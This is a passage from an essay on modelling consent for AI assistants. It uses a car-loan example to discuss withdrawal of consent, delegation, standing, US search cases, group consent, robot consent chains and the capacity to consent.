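In that interval he owes her reasonable attention. For a car loan, this probably means leaving his phone on and checking it before he sets off with a load. Other acts require more. Heir (2025) holds in *Promises and Consent* that when someone consents in advance to an act such as sex, the other person should confirm that the consent still stands.

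### The car loan in the event calculus

The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a logic for working out what is true at a given time from a list of events. It suits consent because its facts persist by default. It needs only two general rules here (the arrow means "if"):

```
HoldsAt(f, t)     ←  Happens(e, s) ∧ Initiates(e, f) ∧ s < t ∧ ¬Clipped(s, f, t)
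Clipped(s, f, t)  ←  Happens(e, u) ∧ Terminates(e, f) ∧ s < u < t
```

The top rule defines a fact f as holding at time t if an earlier event started it and nothing has "clipped" it since. The bottom rule defines an event as clipping a fact if it ends the fact between its start and t. Falling asleep isn't an event that terminates consent, so the parent can sleep without affecting the loan.

The rest describes the loan:

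```
Initiates(AnaSaysYes, Consent)         Terminates(AnaSendsMessage, Consent)
Initiates(BenTakesCar, FuelDuty)       Terminates(BenSettlesFuel, FuelDuty)
Initiates(BenReadsMessage, ReturnNow)  Terminates(BenReturnsCar, ReturnNow)
```

ReturnNow is Ben's duty to bring the car back promptly. He settles the fuel by returning the car with a full tank or by paying Ana for the petrol. He has finished loading by noon, so he needs half an hour to unload the boxes and another half hour to drive back.

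| Time | Latest event | Consent | ReturnNow | FuelDuty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | Ana said yes on Friday | Holds | Not yet | Not yet |
| 09:30 | Ben took the car at 09:00 | Holds | Not yet | Holds |
| 10:30 | Ana changed her mind at 10:00 | Holds | Not yet | Holds |
| 11:30 | Ana sent her message at 11:00 | Ended | Not yet | Holds |
| 12:30 | Ben read it at 12:00 | Ended | Holds | Holds |
| 13:30 | Ben returned the car at 13:00 without refuelling | Ended | Ended | Holds |

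Someone who thinks consent is an attitude would replace AnaSendsMessage in the program with an event for Ana's decision. Consent would then have ended by 10:30, and nothing else in the table would change.

The program should store three times: when Ana sent the message (11:00), when Ben received it (12:00), and the earliest he could return the car (13:00). Until 12:00, he isn't culpable for keeping the car. From 12:00 to 13:00, he may do what is needed to return it, but he may not continue to the new flat. After 13:00, he has no excuse for keeping it. He doesn't need separate permission for the drive home, because Ana's message asks for it. A message such as "Stop driving, the brakes are faulty" would not permit that drive. If the assistant gets the message at 11:00 and holds it back until 12:00, the record should show both times, or the delay will look like bad reception.

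The fuel duty remains because nothing in the list allows withdrawal to end it. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* describes similar lists in eFLINT, where the definition of each act includes the facts it creates and terminates. For example, contracting a valid marriage creates the marriage and terminates the attempt to marry. The language's designers have also formalised its meaning in the event calculus.

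The symbol ¬ before "Clipped" is dangerous because, in practice, the program treats consent as not withdrawn whenever it has no withdrawal on file. This is reasonable if messages can get through. If the phone has been offline since ten, an empty inbox is only weak evidence that Ana hasn't withdrawn her consent, and the assistant should treat it as "unknown" until the phone reconnects.

Ana could also have written, "Have it back by one," to end her consent in advance. An Alberta case shows that a court may still treat the driver as having consent after such a deadline. Krista Pinksen's husband lent her car to Roger Rampersad for a few errands, and Rampersad never brought it back. With Pinksen's agreement, a police officer gave him until 5 a.m. to return it, and he had a collision after that deadline (Gambrill, 2022). According to Mondaq's *Consent to operate a vehicle is an on off switch*,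 the lower court held that the deadline had ended her consent in advance. Canadian Lawyer's *Owner of stolen vehicle still vicariously liable* reports that in 2022 the Court of Appeal held her liable for the collision because Rampersad still counted as having consent to possess the car.

The statute that imposes that liability is meant to protect innocent third parties, so it doesn't settle what Rampersad owed Pinksen. But a program that stores "consent ended" at one o'clock shouldn't treat Ana's liability for the car as ended too.

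### What withdrawal can't undo

A patient who is awake during an operation might tell the surgeon to stop while the wound is open. Stopping at once could kill her, so the surgeon should do only what is needed to make her safe, much as Ben may drive the car back but not on to the new flat.

Other acts are already complete when the agent receives the withdrawal. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that sends a user's address to a restaurant and then fails to get a table. The agent can try elsewhere, but the first restaurant still has the address.

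*Consent verification monitoring* (2022) represents consent to the collection and use of data as an interval of time that opens when someone grants it and closes when she withdraws it. After a non-retroactive withdrawal, a company must stop collecting data but can still use what it collected during the interval. After a retroactive withdrawal, it must also stop using the old data. In both cases, what the company did with the data before the withdrawal remains authorised.

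Even a retroactive withdrawal is hard to carry out once a company has trained a model on the data. Javed, Mussiraliyeva and colleagues write in *Adaptive Consent in Crisis AI* (2026) that a system can immediately exclude a person's records from future training and searches. Removing the records' influence from an existing model may have to wait, as it may require retraining, and methods for "unlearning" data give only partial help. An assistant that receives a withdrawal should tell the person which effects it can still stop.

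The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law on personal data, lets people withdraw consent at any time. Article 7(3), quoted in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023), adds that "It shall be as easy to withdraw as to give consent." Amazon's Alexa lets users share data by saying "I approve", but Seymour and colleagues report earlier criticism that users had to withdraw through a different process. The GDPR doesn't govern the loan of a car, but its standard is a good one for the assistant. If Ana can agree to lend her car in one sentence, she should also need only one sentence to get it back.

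Under the same article, withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. But each later use of data the company already has needs another legal basis, such as a contract, because the GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data.

### Withdrawing part of a consent

Suppose Ana's message had been "Leave the trailer, the hitch is loose." This would end Ben's permission to tow but not his permission for ordinary driving. The program can represent this only if it stores the two permissions as separate facts, so that an event can terminate one without the other. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026), a paper on detecting faulty access controls in web applications, also limits a revocation to the actions it covers, rather than extending it to everything a user can do with an object. The system determines those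 actions from the revocation itself. It keeps the old evidence of permission for auditors, marked as superseded, and doesn't count later successful accesses as evidence of new permission. By the same rule, Ben doesn't regain Ana's consent if he tows the trailer anyway and nobody stops him.

Language models can struggle to stop only the actions that a withdrawal affects. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tested whether models suspend the actions that have lost their support and continue the rest. For example, if action A needs permission 1 and action B needs either permission 1 or permission 2, cancelling permission 1 should stop only A. Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each ran through 350 scenarios under three prompts. They withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have, and followed the whole policy in only one of 3,150 runs. These are small, older models, so the results are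 a poor guide to the best current agents. Extra training raised the smallest model's share of correct decisions from about half to between 83% and 92%, but in some tests the model then withdrew actions it should have kept.

The two systems differ on doubtful messages. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning* accepts a revocation only if its credibility is above a set level. Abouzahra's policy obeys a weakly authenticated stop, but never widens a permission on such evidence. The first approach makes sense for a monitor that would otherwise raise false alarms, but an assistant in the middle of a task should follow the second. If the assistant receives "I need it back" from a number it doesn't recognise, Ben can stop loading while the assistant checks with Ana.

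### When others hold the permission too

Suppose Ben's cousin is driving the second load, and Ben's assistant has given the cousin's assistant a digital key to the car. Whether Ben may pass the permission on is a separate question. Ana's message goes only to Ben's assistant. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that a withdrawal partway through a delegated task may not reach every agent, so another agent may continue as though the consent still held.

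One remedy is to cancel every permission that derives from the one Ana has withdrawn. *Delegation Management Modeling in a Security Policy based Environment* (2013) calls a revocation local if it affects only the people who received the permission directly, and global if it also affects everyone they authorised. To carry out a global one, a program has to know where each permission came from. *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (2019) checks at each point in time whether a chain of authorisations connects a person to the original source. Deleting Ben's link would cut off the cousin too, unless another chain connects him to Ana. In Abouzahra's policy, likewise, a permission that Ana gave the cousin directly would survive the loss of Ben's. (In this case it wouldn't help him, since "I need it back" clearly applies to everyone who has the car.)

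*EPTL* (2017), a logic for systems whose parts receive information about events at different times, can express the rule that nobody may perform an operation after a revocation until there is a new grant. But the cousin's assistant can't obey a revocation it hasn't received. Javed and colleagues add that one organisation may respect the terms of a consent while another loses them because it labels its data differently.

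The other remedy is to pass on only short-lived permissions. Suppose the cousin's key works for 15 minutes at a time, and Ben's assistant renewed it at 11:59, a minute before it learned of Ana's message. The assistant then stops renewing the key, which expires at 12:14 even if the cousin's phone is offline. But if the cousin's assistant had issued its own 15-minute key to a friend at 12:13, the friend could drive until 12:28. With n links, the delay can approach n × 15 minutes. To prevent this, no permission should outlast the one it comes from, so that both keys expire at 12:14.

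Ben's assistant can issue these renewals without asking Ana again for as long as her original consent holds, even if she is asleep. Asking her every 15 minutes would probably train her to say yes without reading, as cookie banners have done on the web. The main drawback is that a lost connection also ends permissions Ana never withdrew, which could leave the cousin by the roadside with a car that won't start. A digital key should therefore let him finish driving to a safe place.

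Using both remedies makes sense because cancellation is fast and expiry still works if the cancellation message gets lost. Neither recovers data an agent has already copied.

| Field | Car loan |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Ana can withdraw at any time, by any message. Sent Saturday 11:00, received 12:00, car returned 13:00 |

If Ana writes at two o'clock, "False alarm, you can have it again," she gives a new consent. The program should add a new record and keep the old one, because the old one explains why Ben had the car that morning. It should also ask her whether she still wants the car back by midnight.

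## Who may give consent, and for whom

The record so far rests on the assumption that the car was Ana's to lend. She owns only part of it, so the program has to check whether she has standing, which is the normative power to consent to a particular act involving a particular thing or person. Someone who lacks standing permits nothing, even if they speak sincerely, freely and clearly.

In Chadha's example, Penelope tells Quintin he may borrow her car and use a pen, but the pen is really Rex's, so she lacks standing over it. Chadha concludes that people who consent on their own behalf can waive a claim against an act only if they had that claim to begin with. If Quintin uses the pen, he wrongs Rex. He doesn't wrong Penelope, but he wouldn't have wronged her without her permission either. A program that checked only whether Penelope could complain would return "no" and might wrongly treat the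 act as permitted. It should first check whose claims the act affects, and then whether somebody with power over each of those claims has consented.

People can also lose standing without knowing it. In an example from Manson's *The Scope of Consent*, two people own something jointly and either may sell it. One sells it, and the other, who hasn't heard, tells a friend he may use it. Her words mean what they would have meant before the sale, but they no longer permit anything. The program should therefore check standing when someone consents and again before the act. If Ana sold the car on Friday night, Ben would need the buyer's consent to use the car on Saturday.

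### Whose yes counts

Rules about standing have the form "X counts as Y in context C", which the philosopher John Searle made well known. *Social Practices* (2022) adds a role to this form and defines it in logic. One act counts as another, for people in a given role and context, if it brings about everything the other would. For example, a lecturer raising her hand in front of a class counts as starting the class, but it wouldn't if a student did it. Raising her hand is still a different act from starting the class, because it also leaves her hand in the air.

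The definition also requires everyone involved to share the belief that the act has this effect. That makes sense for starting a class, but it is too strict for consent. If Ana leaves Ben a note and he hasn't read it, they have no shared belief about it, yet on Manson's and Dougherty's accounts she has already consented. A rule for consent can drop this requirement and keep the rest:

```
k1:  Consents(x, y, a), Standing(x, z, a)  ⇒P  Does(y, a)    as regards z
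```

Here x gives consent, y receives it, a is the act, and z is the person whose claim is at stake. When Ana consents for herself, x and z are both Ana. Nothing in the program supports "Standing(Penelope, Rex, use the pen)", so k1 gives Quintin no permission with respect to Rex.

The rule must include a third person because someone other than the holder of the claim can give consent. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* explains that a power in eFLINT links a performer to a recipient, who receives its effects. A mother who consents to her baby's operation changes what the surgeon owes the baby, so a record of her consent has to name all three.

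When the program checks standing also matters. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) models activity as a series of transitions and writes pow(a, t) for agent a's power to perform transition t. A transition triggers its prescribed updates whether or not the agent had the power. The power determines only whether the act was legitimate, and the model doesn't separately determine whether an act without it has its intended effect. That may be enough for reviewing past acts, but a program that recorded Quintin's permission first and found the power missing later would have let him use the pen in the meantime. In k1, standing is a condition of getting any permission.

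### Consenting for someone else

Chadha sets aside cases in which a parent consents to surgery on an infant. Manson discusses them briefly, saying that parents can make exceptions to their own children's rights against being touched, but not to the rights of other people's children. For example, a father can let a nurse vaccinate his daughter but not her friend.

As children grow up, they normally become the only people who can permit their own treatment. Manson asks whether parents should lose their power to permit it in a single step or share that power with the child for a time. Under one form of sharing, parents would keep only an "emergency" power to permit life-saving treatment that an adolescent refuses.

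| Treatment of a 15-year-old | Single step at 18 | Shared power |
|---|---|---|
| She agrees to have a mole removed, and her parents haven't answered | Not permitted | Permitted |
| She refuses to have the mole removed, and her parents agree to it | Permitted | Not permitted |
| She refuses a life-saving operation, and her parents agree to it | Permitted | Permitted |

The ages and the mole are only illustrative, and the law differs between countries. In the last row under shared power, the girl could have permitted the operation herself but can't block it. A program therefore has to store the power to permit and the power to refuse separately. It also needs an end date or a birthday for parental standing. Otherwise it will let a mother consent for her thirty-year-old son.

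Standing to consent can depend on the act as well as on the person's age. The US Supreme Court has quoted a legal treatise suggesting that a child of eight might be able to let police into the part of a house where any salesman might go. Nobody would expect the child to authorise a search of the parents' bedroom. Whether someone understands enough to consent for herself is a question of capacity, which also affects whether the consent is valid.

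An adult's guardian usually gets the authority to consent from a court order, so the program should use that order to determine what the guardian may permit. If the order covers medical treatment but not property, the guardian can consent to a hip operation but can't lend out the patient's car.

People can also authorise somebody to act for them, which lawyers call a mandate. *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) applies European law on mandates to software agents that shop and book for their users. An agent has no legal personality, so the consent is always a person's. The agent's click binds the user only if it acts within the authority she gave it, or if the other side could reasonably rely on its apparent authority. The European digital identity wallet could carry a certificate of that authority, for example to spend up to €100, which a shop could check online.

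Rida deals with contracts, but the same structure works for a loan. Suppose Ana has told her own assistant that it may lend the car to friends for up to a day. If it agrees to lend Ben the car for Saturday, she has consented through it, but if it agrees to a fortnight, it has exceeded its mandate. Ben's assistant should ask to see the mandate instead of relying on how confident the other program sounds.

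Officials give a different kind of consent. In many places, people need an official's "building consent" before they can build a house. Manson points out that the power to give it belongs to the official's role, so her successor inherits it, and that she must follow criteria about matters such as location and materials. Ana needs no such criteria and may lend the car on a whim. The record of an official's consent should name the office and the criteria as well as the person who signed.

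If the official approves a house that fails the criteria, the approval has no effect if the criteria limit her power. If they only impose a duty on her, the approval stands until someone overturns it, much as Ana's yes would release Ben even if she had promised her insurer never to lend the car. The program can't determine from the word "criteria" whether they limit her power or only impose a duty, so it has to take the answer from the law that created the office.

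### Shared homes and police searches

American courts have worked out detailed rules on consent by people who share a home. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search a home unless someone with authority consents. The cases are useful here because the judges relied heavily on ordinary expectations about who may let people in. They are about whether a search was reasonable, so they don't settle what housemates owe each other.

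In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that consent from someone with "common authority" over a place is valid against an absent person who shares that authority. Police had arrested a suspected bank robber in the front yard of the Wisconsin house where he lived, but didn't ask him whether they could search it. Gayle Graff let them in, and they found $4,995 in the closet of a bedroom that she said she shared with him. The Court sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider whether Graff had common authority.

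Common authority comes from shared use of a property, with joint access or control for most purposes, not from ownership itself. A landlord therefore can't consent to a search of a tenant's house, even though he owns it. The Court reasoned that people who share a home accept the risk that one of them will let someone into the common areas.

In *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police may enter a home with the consent of someone who has no authority over it, if the facts available to them would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe she does. Gail Fischer told police that Edward Rodriguez had beaten her in "our" apartment. She unlocked it with her key, and they found cocaine inside. She had in fact moved out almost a month earlier, paid no rent, and, by her own trial testimony, taken the key without his knowledge. The Court agreed with the Illinois court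 that she had no common authority over the apartment, but sent the case back for that court to decide whether the police could reasonably have believed she did. Police must inquire further if the circumstances would make a reasonably cautious person doubt such a claim.

Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that a housemate's consent is valid because the other resident has given up some privacy by sharing the home. Rodriguez was no longer sharing his apartment with Fischer, and Marshall thought a mistake by the police couldn't change that.

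In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), two occupants who were both present disagreed about whether police could search their house. Scott Randolph refused. An officer then asked his estranged wife, Janet, who agreed and led the officer to a drinking straw with cocaine residue on it. The Court held, by five votes to three, that a physically present occupant's refusal makes the search invalid "as to him". The Court reasoned that a visitor wouldn't feel free to enter on one tenant's invitation while another stood there saying "stay out", and that neither tenant outranks the other unless the household has a recognised hierarchy, such as parent and child.

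The Court also held that police don't have to look for people who might object, as long as they don't remove someone to avoid an objection. The Court admitted that this was a fine line, since Matlock had been sitting in a squad car nearby. Police may also enter over an objection to protect someone from violence.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fernandez v. California* (2014) then narrowed the effect of an objection. Walter Fernandez told police at the door that they had no right to come in. They arrested him on suspicion of beating Roxanne Rojas, who lived with him, and about an hour later she agreed to a search. The Court held that his objection no longer counted because a lawful arrest had removed him before she consented.

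In the notation used for the car loan, the four decisions come to this:

```
m0:  LivesThere(z)                                     ⇒O  ¬Search
m1:  Consents(x), SharesAuthority(x, z)                ⇒P   Search
m2:  Consents(x), SeemsToShareAuthority(x, z)          ⇒P   Search
m3:  Refuses(z), PresentWhenAsked(z)                   ⇒O  ¬Search
m1 > m0     m2 > m0     m3 > m1     m3 > m2
```

Every conclusion is stated "as regards z". The rules do not cover warrants or emergencies. In m2, "seems" means that the police have reasonable grounds for their belief. Matlock falls under m1 because nobody asked him, and Fernandez does too because he was in custody by the time Rojas agreed. Rule m2 might apply to Rodriguez, and m3 protects Randolph.

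Rule m2 is a bad model for an assistant. The Court defended it by saying that the question was whether the search was unreasonable, not whether anyone had waived Rodriguez's right. As with apparent consent, a reasonable belief excuses the person who acts on it but leaves the other person's claim in place. So if Ana's ex-flatmate lends Ben the car and he reasonably believes she is an owner, the program should record that Ben had no consent but wasn't to blame.

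An assistant also has less excuse than the police for not looking for objectors, because it can send Carla a message in a few seconds. The Court thought that requiring the police to look for them would take up time in the field and turn every case into a dispute about how hard the police had tried.

Standing objections are harder. If Carla says in March that nobody may borrow the car, does her objection still hold in December? The U.S. Supreme Court raised this problem in *Fernandez* with the example of a husband who objects to a search and then goes to prison for 15 years, and asked whether his wife should still be unable to consent ten years later. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, replied that the police could hardly have forgotten Fernandez's refusal within an hour, and quoted another judge's remark that only in a "Hobbesian world" do people's obligations depend on what others are there to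 enforce. Ginsburg's side seems better for a program, which needn't ignore Carla just because she is out, since it can store her objection with a date and ask her about it once it gets old.

### A group photograph and Carla's half of the car

Suppose five friends appear in a photograph and one of them wants to post it online. Assume that each has a claim against the others' posting it. There are at least three rules the group could use:

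- **Unanimity:** everyone must say yes.
- **Veto:** one yes is enough, unless somebody says no.
- **Threshold:** a large enough share of the group must say yes.

Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, gives a formula for thresholds that can also weight people by their stake in the decision. If sᵢ is person i's stake, cᵢ is 1 when that person consents and 0 otherwise, and θ is the threshold, the group has authorised the decision when:

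Σ sᵢcᵢ ≥ θ · Σ sᵢ

Farzulla's "axiom" is the case θ = 1, which is unanimity among everyone with a stake. Lower thresholds represent majority procedures, and Farzulla calls them relaxations that don't satisfy the axiom. With equal stakes and θ = 0.6, the rules give these results:

| Answers | Unanimity | Veto | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five yes | Post | Post | Post |
| Four yes, one silent | Don't post | Post | Post |
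| Four yes, one no | Don't post | Don't post | Post |
| One yes, four silent | Don't post | Post | Don't post |

The formula assigns silence and refusal the same value, 0, so no choice of θ turns it into a veto rule. A program that supports vetoes needs the three values "yes", "no" and "unknown".

Unequal stakes change the result in the third row. Suppose the friend who says no looks drunk in the picture and might lose her job over it, so the group gives her a stake of 6 and the others 1 each. The share in favour falls from 80% to 40%, below the threshold. This protects her, but only because the group chose 6. A stranger in the background with a stake of zero has no say. Farzulla accepts that anyone who uses the formula has to defend both the stakes and the list of people affected.

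A more basic problem with thresholds as a model of consent is that if the fifth friend has a claim of her own, the other four can't waive it by outvoting her, any more than Penelope can waive Rex's. A majority vote binds her only if she agreed to decide things that way, perhaps by joining a club whose rules say so. The default for the photograph should therefore be unanimity. The friends can also crop her out, which leaves only their own four claims.

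Under unanimity, Ben needs a yes from both Ana and Carla. Under a veto rule, Ana's yes is enough unless Carla refuses. If their stakes are equal, a threshold of exactly half lets Ana lend the car even if Carla refuses, and any higher threshold is the same as unanimity. Unequal shares of ownership could let one of them decide alone, though ownership is a poor measure of stake if the minority owner needs the car for work on Saturday.

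Property law offers Ana some support. *Randolph* quotes a standard formulation under which each co-owner may use the whole home as if she were its sole owner, limited only by the others' equal right. In a separate opinion in *Fernandez*, Justice Scalia found limited authority for the view that a guest invited by one co-tenant isn't trespassing, even if another forbids the visit. But a guest usually doesn't stop the other tenant from using the home. Carla can't use the car while Ben has it, so lending it to him for Saturday looks more like giving away her use of it that day than like inviting a guest.

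The assistant should therefore ask Carla. If she says no, Ben should leave the car. If she doesn't answer, whether Ben may take it depends on what the owners have arranged. If Carla once told Ana, "Lend it to whoever you like, as long as it's back by Sunday," then Ana has standing over Carla's claim too, and k1 applies twice, once for each owner. If Ana merely reports that Carla won't mind, her report is evidence about Carla, and it may excuse Ben if it turns out to be wrong.

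### Three things called delegation

With that remark, Carla would have given Ana the power to consent on her behalf. People call this delegation, but they also use the word when Ben gets help with his move and when he hands the car to someone else.

**Using a permission through a helper.** Ben's assistant unlocks the car for him, and his cousin lifts boxes into the back. Both acts are part of Ben's own use of the car, so neither helper needs separate consent from Ana. But a helper can't take over an act when the consent depends on who performs it. For example, a patient who agrees to an operation by a particular surgeon hasn't agreed to let a trainee do it.

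**Passing the permission on.** The cousin needs Ana's permission to drive the second load. Her claim holds against each person who might take the car, and she made an exception only for Ben. She may have good reasons to care who drives, such as her insurance. Ben's assistant should have asked her before it sent the cousin a digital key.

A person can pass the power to consent on to someone else. Before going abroad, Ana might ask a neighbour who can't drive to decide who borrows her car. The neighbour could then permit Ben to drive it, but Ben couldn't permit anyone else to.

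```
Helper:      May(Ben, a), Helps(h, Ben, a)                       ⇒P  Does(h, a)
Passing on:  May(Ben, a), MayPassOn(Ben, a), Passes(Ben, h, a)   ⇒P  Does(h, a)
Power:       Empowers(Ana, n, a)                                 ⇒   Standing(n, Ana, a)
```

Ana needs to answer each line separately, because a yes to one is little indication of her answers to the others. A further question is whether the neighbour may appoint a substitute when she goes on holiday herself.

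### Consent chains between robots

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* argues that consent loses detail and context each time one robot delegates a task to another. It proposes the Consent Runtime Verification Framework for Embodied Agents (CoRVE), which stores each consent as a six-part tuple, C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩. Ana's consent would fit roughly as follows.

| Part | Meaning | Car loan |
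|---|---|---|
| H | The human who consents | Ana |
| A | The types of act she authorises | Ordinary driving |
| S | The places or parts of the body covered | Not stated |
| T | The start and end of the consent | Saturday |
| E | Acts she explicitly excludes | None stated |
| P | Whether anyone may delegate the consent further (1 or 0) | 0 |

P is 0 by default, so robots may not delegate unless someone sets it to 1. This default is sensible because, if it is wrong, the result is an unnecessary question. An unclassified act should stay outside the scope for the same reason.

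CoRVE also records every hand-over and measures "scope creep", the share of a robot's assumed permissions that lies outside the original consent. The score stays at zero if each robot passes on only part of the permissions it received. Another layer rates how hard an action is to undo, and the system must always ask the human again before an irreversible action such as a surgical incision.

For other actions it calculates a risk score from four numbers between 0 and 1: irreversibility, time since the consent, length of the chain, and vagueness of the original words. In the worked example, a patient consents to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. The nurse passes the delivery of medicine to a pharmacy robot, which passes the task of giving it to a bedside robot three hours later. Irreversibility counts for twice as much as each of the other three:

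| Factor | Value | Weight | Adds to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Time since the consent | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Length of the chain | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Vagueness of the words | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The total of 0.495 is above the example's threshold of 0.45, so the system asks the patient again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the system proceeds without asking again.

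The example shows how the calculation works but doesn't test it. The paper analyses three scenarios, in a hospital, a home and a factory, and reports no experiment. It calls its notation conceptual scaffolding and leaves the weights and the threshold for later empirical work.

There are gaps in the formalism too. The hospital scenario never sets P, and at its default value of 0, the nurse robot couldn't have delegated anything, whatever the risk score. CoRVE also detects that giving medicine isn't among the acts the patient authorised. That alone should be enough to make it ask, because a low risk score can't replace missing consent. In the factory scenario, the system detects that a second robot is outside the "agent set" of the worker's consent, but the tuple has no part that lists agents.

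A single yes-or-no flag also can't distinguish a helper from a new driver or from a neighbour with power to consent. If Ana's 0 rules out all three, Ben's assistant can't unlock the car for him. If she changes it to 1 so that the assistant can help, the cousin may get the keys. The tuple has room for only one human, so it can't hold Carla's answer beside Ana's, and consent from groups is left to future work. It also doesn't record whether H has the standing to consent. In the home scenario, the resident tells a robot to keep the house tidy, and the system stops to ask her about each item of expired food before throwing it out. If some of the food belongs to her flatmate, the system needs the flatmate's consent for those items instead.

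For the car loan, separate entries avoid most of these problems.

| Field | Car loan |
|---|---|
| Standing | Ana, for her own claim as joint owner. Carla, for hers: not yet asked |
| Delegation: helpers | Allowed for loading, unlocking and similar tasks |
| Delegation: other drivers | Unknown, so ask Ana, and Carla too |
| Delegation: power to consent | None given to Ben |

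## Capacity, pressure and deception

Someone with standing can say yes without permitting anything. Ana might agree to lend Ben the car while a sedative impairs her judgment, or because he has threatened her or lied about why he needs it. In each case she has performed an act of consent, but the act is invalid, so Ben's duty to her is unchanged.

### The ability to decide

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, describe the abilities that consent usually requires. The person consenting must be able to reason, understand her options, appreciate the consequences of her decision, and decide for relevant reasons. She must also be able to follow values and wishes that are truly her own. Psychiatrists assess similar abilities when deciding whether a patient can agree to treatment.

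Ana can have these abilities for one decision and lack them for another. An hour after a dentist has sedated her, she may understand what it means to lend Ben an umbrella but be unable to follow the terms of his offer to buy her share of the car. American contract law has a similar test. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) quotes a rule that lets a person cancel a contract if mental illness left her unable to understand "the nature and consequences of the transaction". The same person could fail that test for a mortgage and pass it for a bus ticket. So a program that stores "Ana has capacity" must also store the decision and the time it applies to.

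People who can make a careful decision don't always make one. Ana may be able to weigh up the loan but say yes without thinking because she wants to get back to her film. Many philosophers hold that consent is valid only if the person giving it actually decides in a rational or informed way. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers tested whether ordinary people agree. In their first study, each participant read about someone who agreed to ankle surgery, sex or a police search. In one version he thought it over carefully, in another he could have done so but didn't, and in the last he was incapable of it. In their second study, they used only the surgery case and gave concrete reasons for the poor decision, such as impulse, peer pressure or superstition. They also specified that surgery was the wrong choice in the versions where the patient decided badly. Participants rated how valid the consent was from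 1 to 7.

| Study | Participants | Able, and thinks it over | Able, but doesn't think | Unable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or search | 364 | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Surgery, with concrete failings | 384 | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Sale of a bracelet | 153 | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In the third study, Jessica is in hospital and tells Sam that he may sell her diamond bracelet. Melanie buys it online, knowing nothing about Jessica. When Jessica had thought the sale over, 81% of participants considered Melanie the rightful owner. The share fell to 57% when Jessica could have thought it over but didn't, and to 21% when heavy medication had made her unable to. Participants' judgments about whether an innocent buyer owned the bracelet therefore depended on the validity of Jessica's consent.

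Failing to think did lower the ratings in the bracelet study, but participants there also doubted that a hospital patient was as clear-headed as the story claimed. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, so this study deserves less weight than the other two. Even so, all three suggest that lack of ability matters more to people than lack of thought. An assistant that followed these findings would look for signs that Ana wasn't capable of deciding, but it wouldn't question her just because she answered quickly.

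### Threats, offers and unequal power

*Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) describes an officer who threatens a wrongly arrested protester with prison unless he joins a research study. The protester joins, but his consent is invalid. A popular test separates threats from offers by comparing the proposal with a baseline. On this test, a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave the person below the baseline, and not coercive if refusing would change nothing and accepting would put her above the baseline.

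Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose Ben borrowed Ana's bicycle last month and now tells her, "You can have it back if you lend me the car." Compared with her situation today, this is an offer, because she has no bicycle and could get one. But Ben already owes her the bicycle. The philosopher Robert Nozick defined coercion partly by a moral baseline, which is what would happen if people did their duty. By that standard, Ben is threatening to keep what is hers. If he instead offers her £50 to borrow the car for the day, she loses nothing by refusing.

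Dougherty leaves open whether some offers can invalidate consent as well. Singh similarly asks whether it is right to rely on consent from someone who is desperate. Ben hasn't coerced Ana, but if she needs the £50 to avoid eviction, he may be taking advantage of her. The baseline test can't show whether that invalidates her consent.

People can also feel unable to refuse when nobody has threatened or offered anything. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019), researchers asked 209 people in a laboratory to hand over their phones for a search, a highly intrusive request. Almost all of them did, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. Far fewer people in a separate sample thought that a reasonable person would agree. Sommers and Bohns conclude that judges and juries probably underestimate how much pressure people feel when the police ask. According to Behavioral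 Scientist's *How Psychology Could Change the Way We Understand Consent*, over 90% of police searches in the United States are based on consent, and officers there don't have to tell people that they can refuse.

If Ben is Ana's manager, a program shouldn't conclude from this alone that her yes is invalid, because some people gladly lend things to their managers. But it should take care in how it asks because of the relationship. A message such as "Ben can hire a van if you'd rather not" makes it easier for Ana to refuse, though she may still not feel free to.

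### How much the giver must understand

Consent requires some understanding of what one is permitting, though nobody understands everything about it. In an example from *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, by Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich, Daria asks to kiss Ezra. He thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough and says yes, so he hasn't consented to a kiss.

Some bioethicists hold that consent must be an autonomous decision, so a patient must understand an operation's nature, purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives to it. Dougherty points out that if valid consent required all this, malpractice would be widespread, because patients regularly fail to understand basic facts that doctors have explained to them.

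Millum and Bromwich require much less. The giver must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other person is asking her to permit. To meet the last requirement, she and the receiver must share an understanding of which boundaries between them her consent would move. For example, a patient who agrees to let a doctor "draw" his blood must know that the doctor will take blood from his arm with a needle. If he thinks the doctor wants to sketch it, his agreement doesn't permit her to use the needle.

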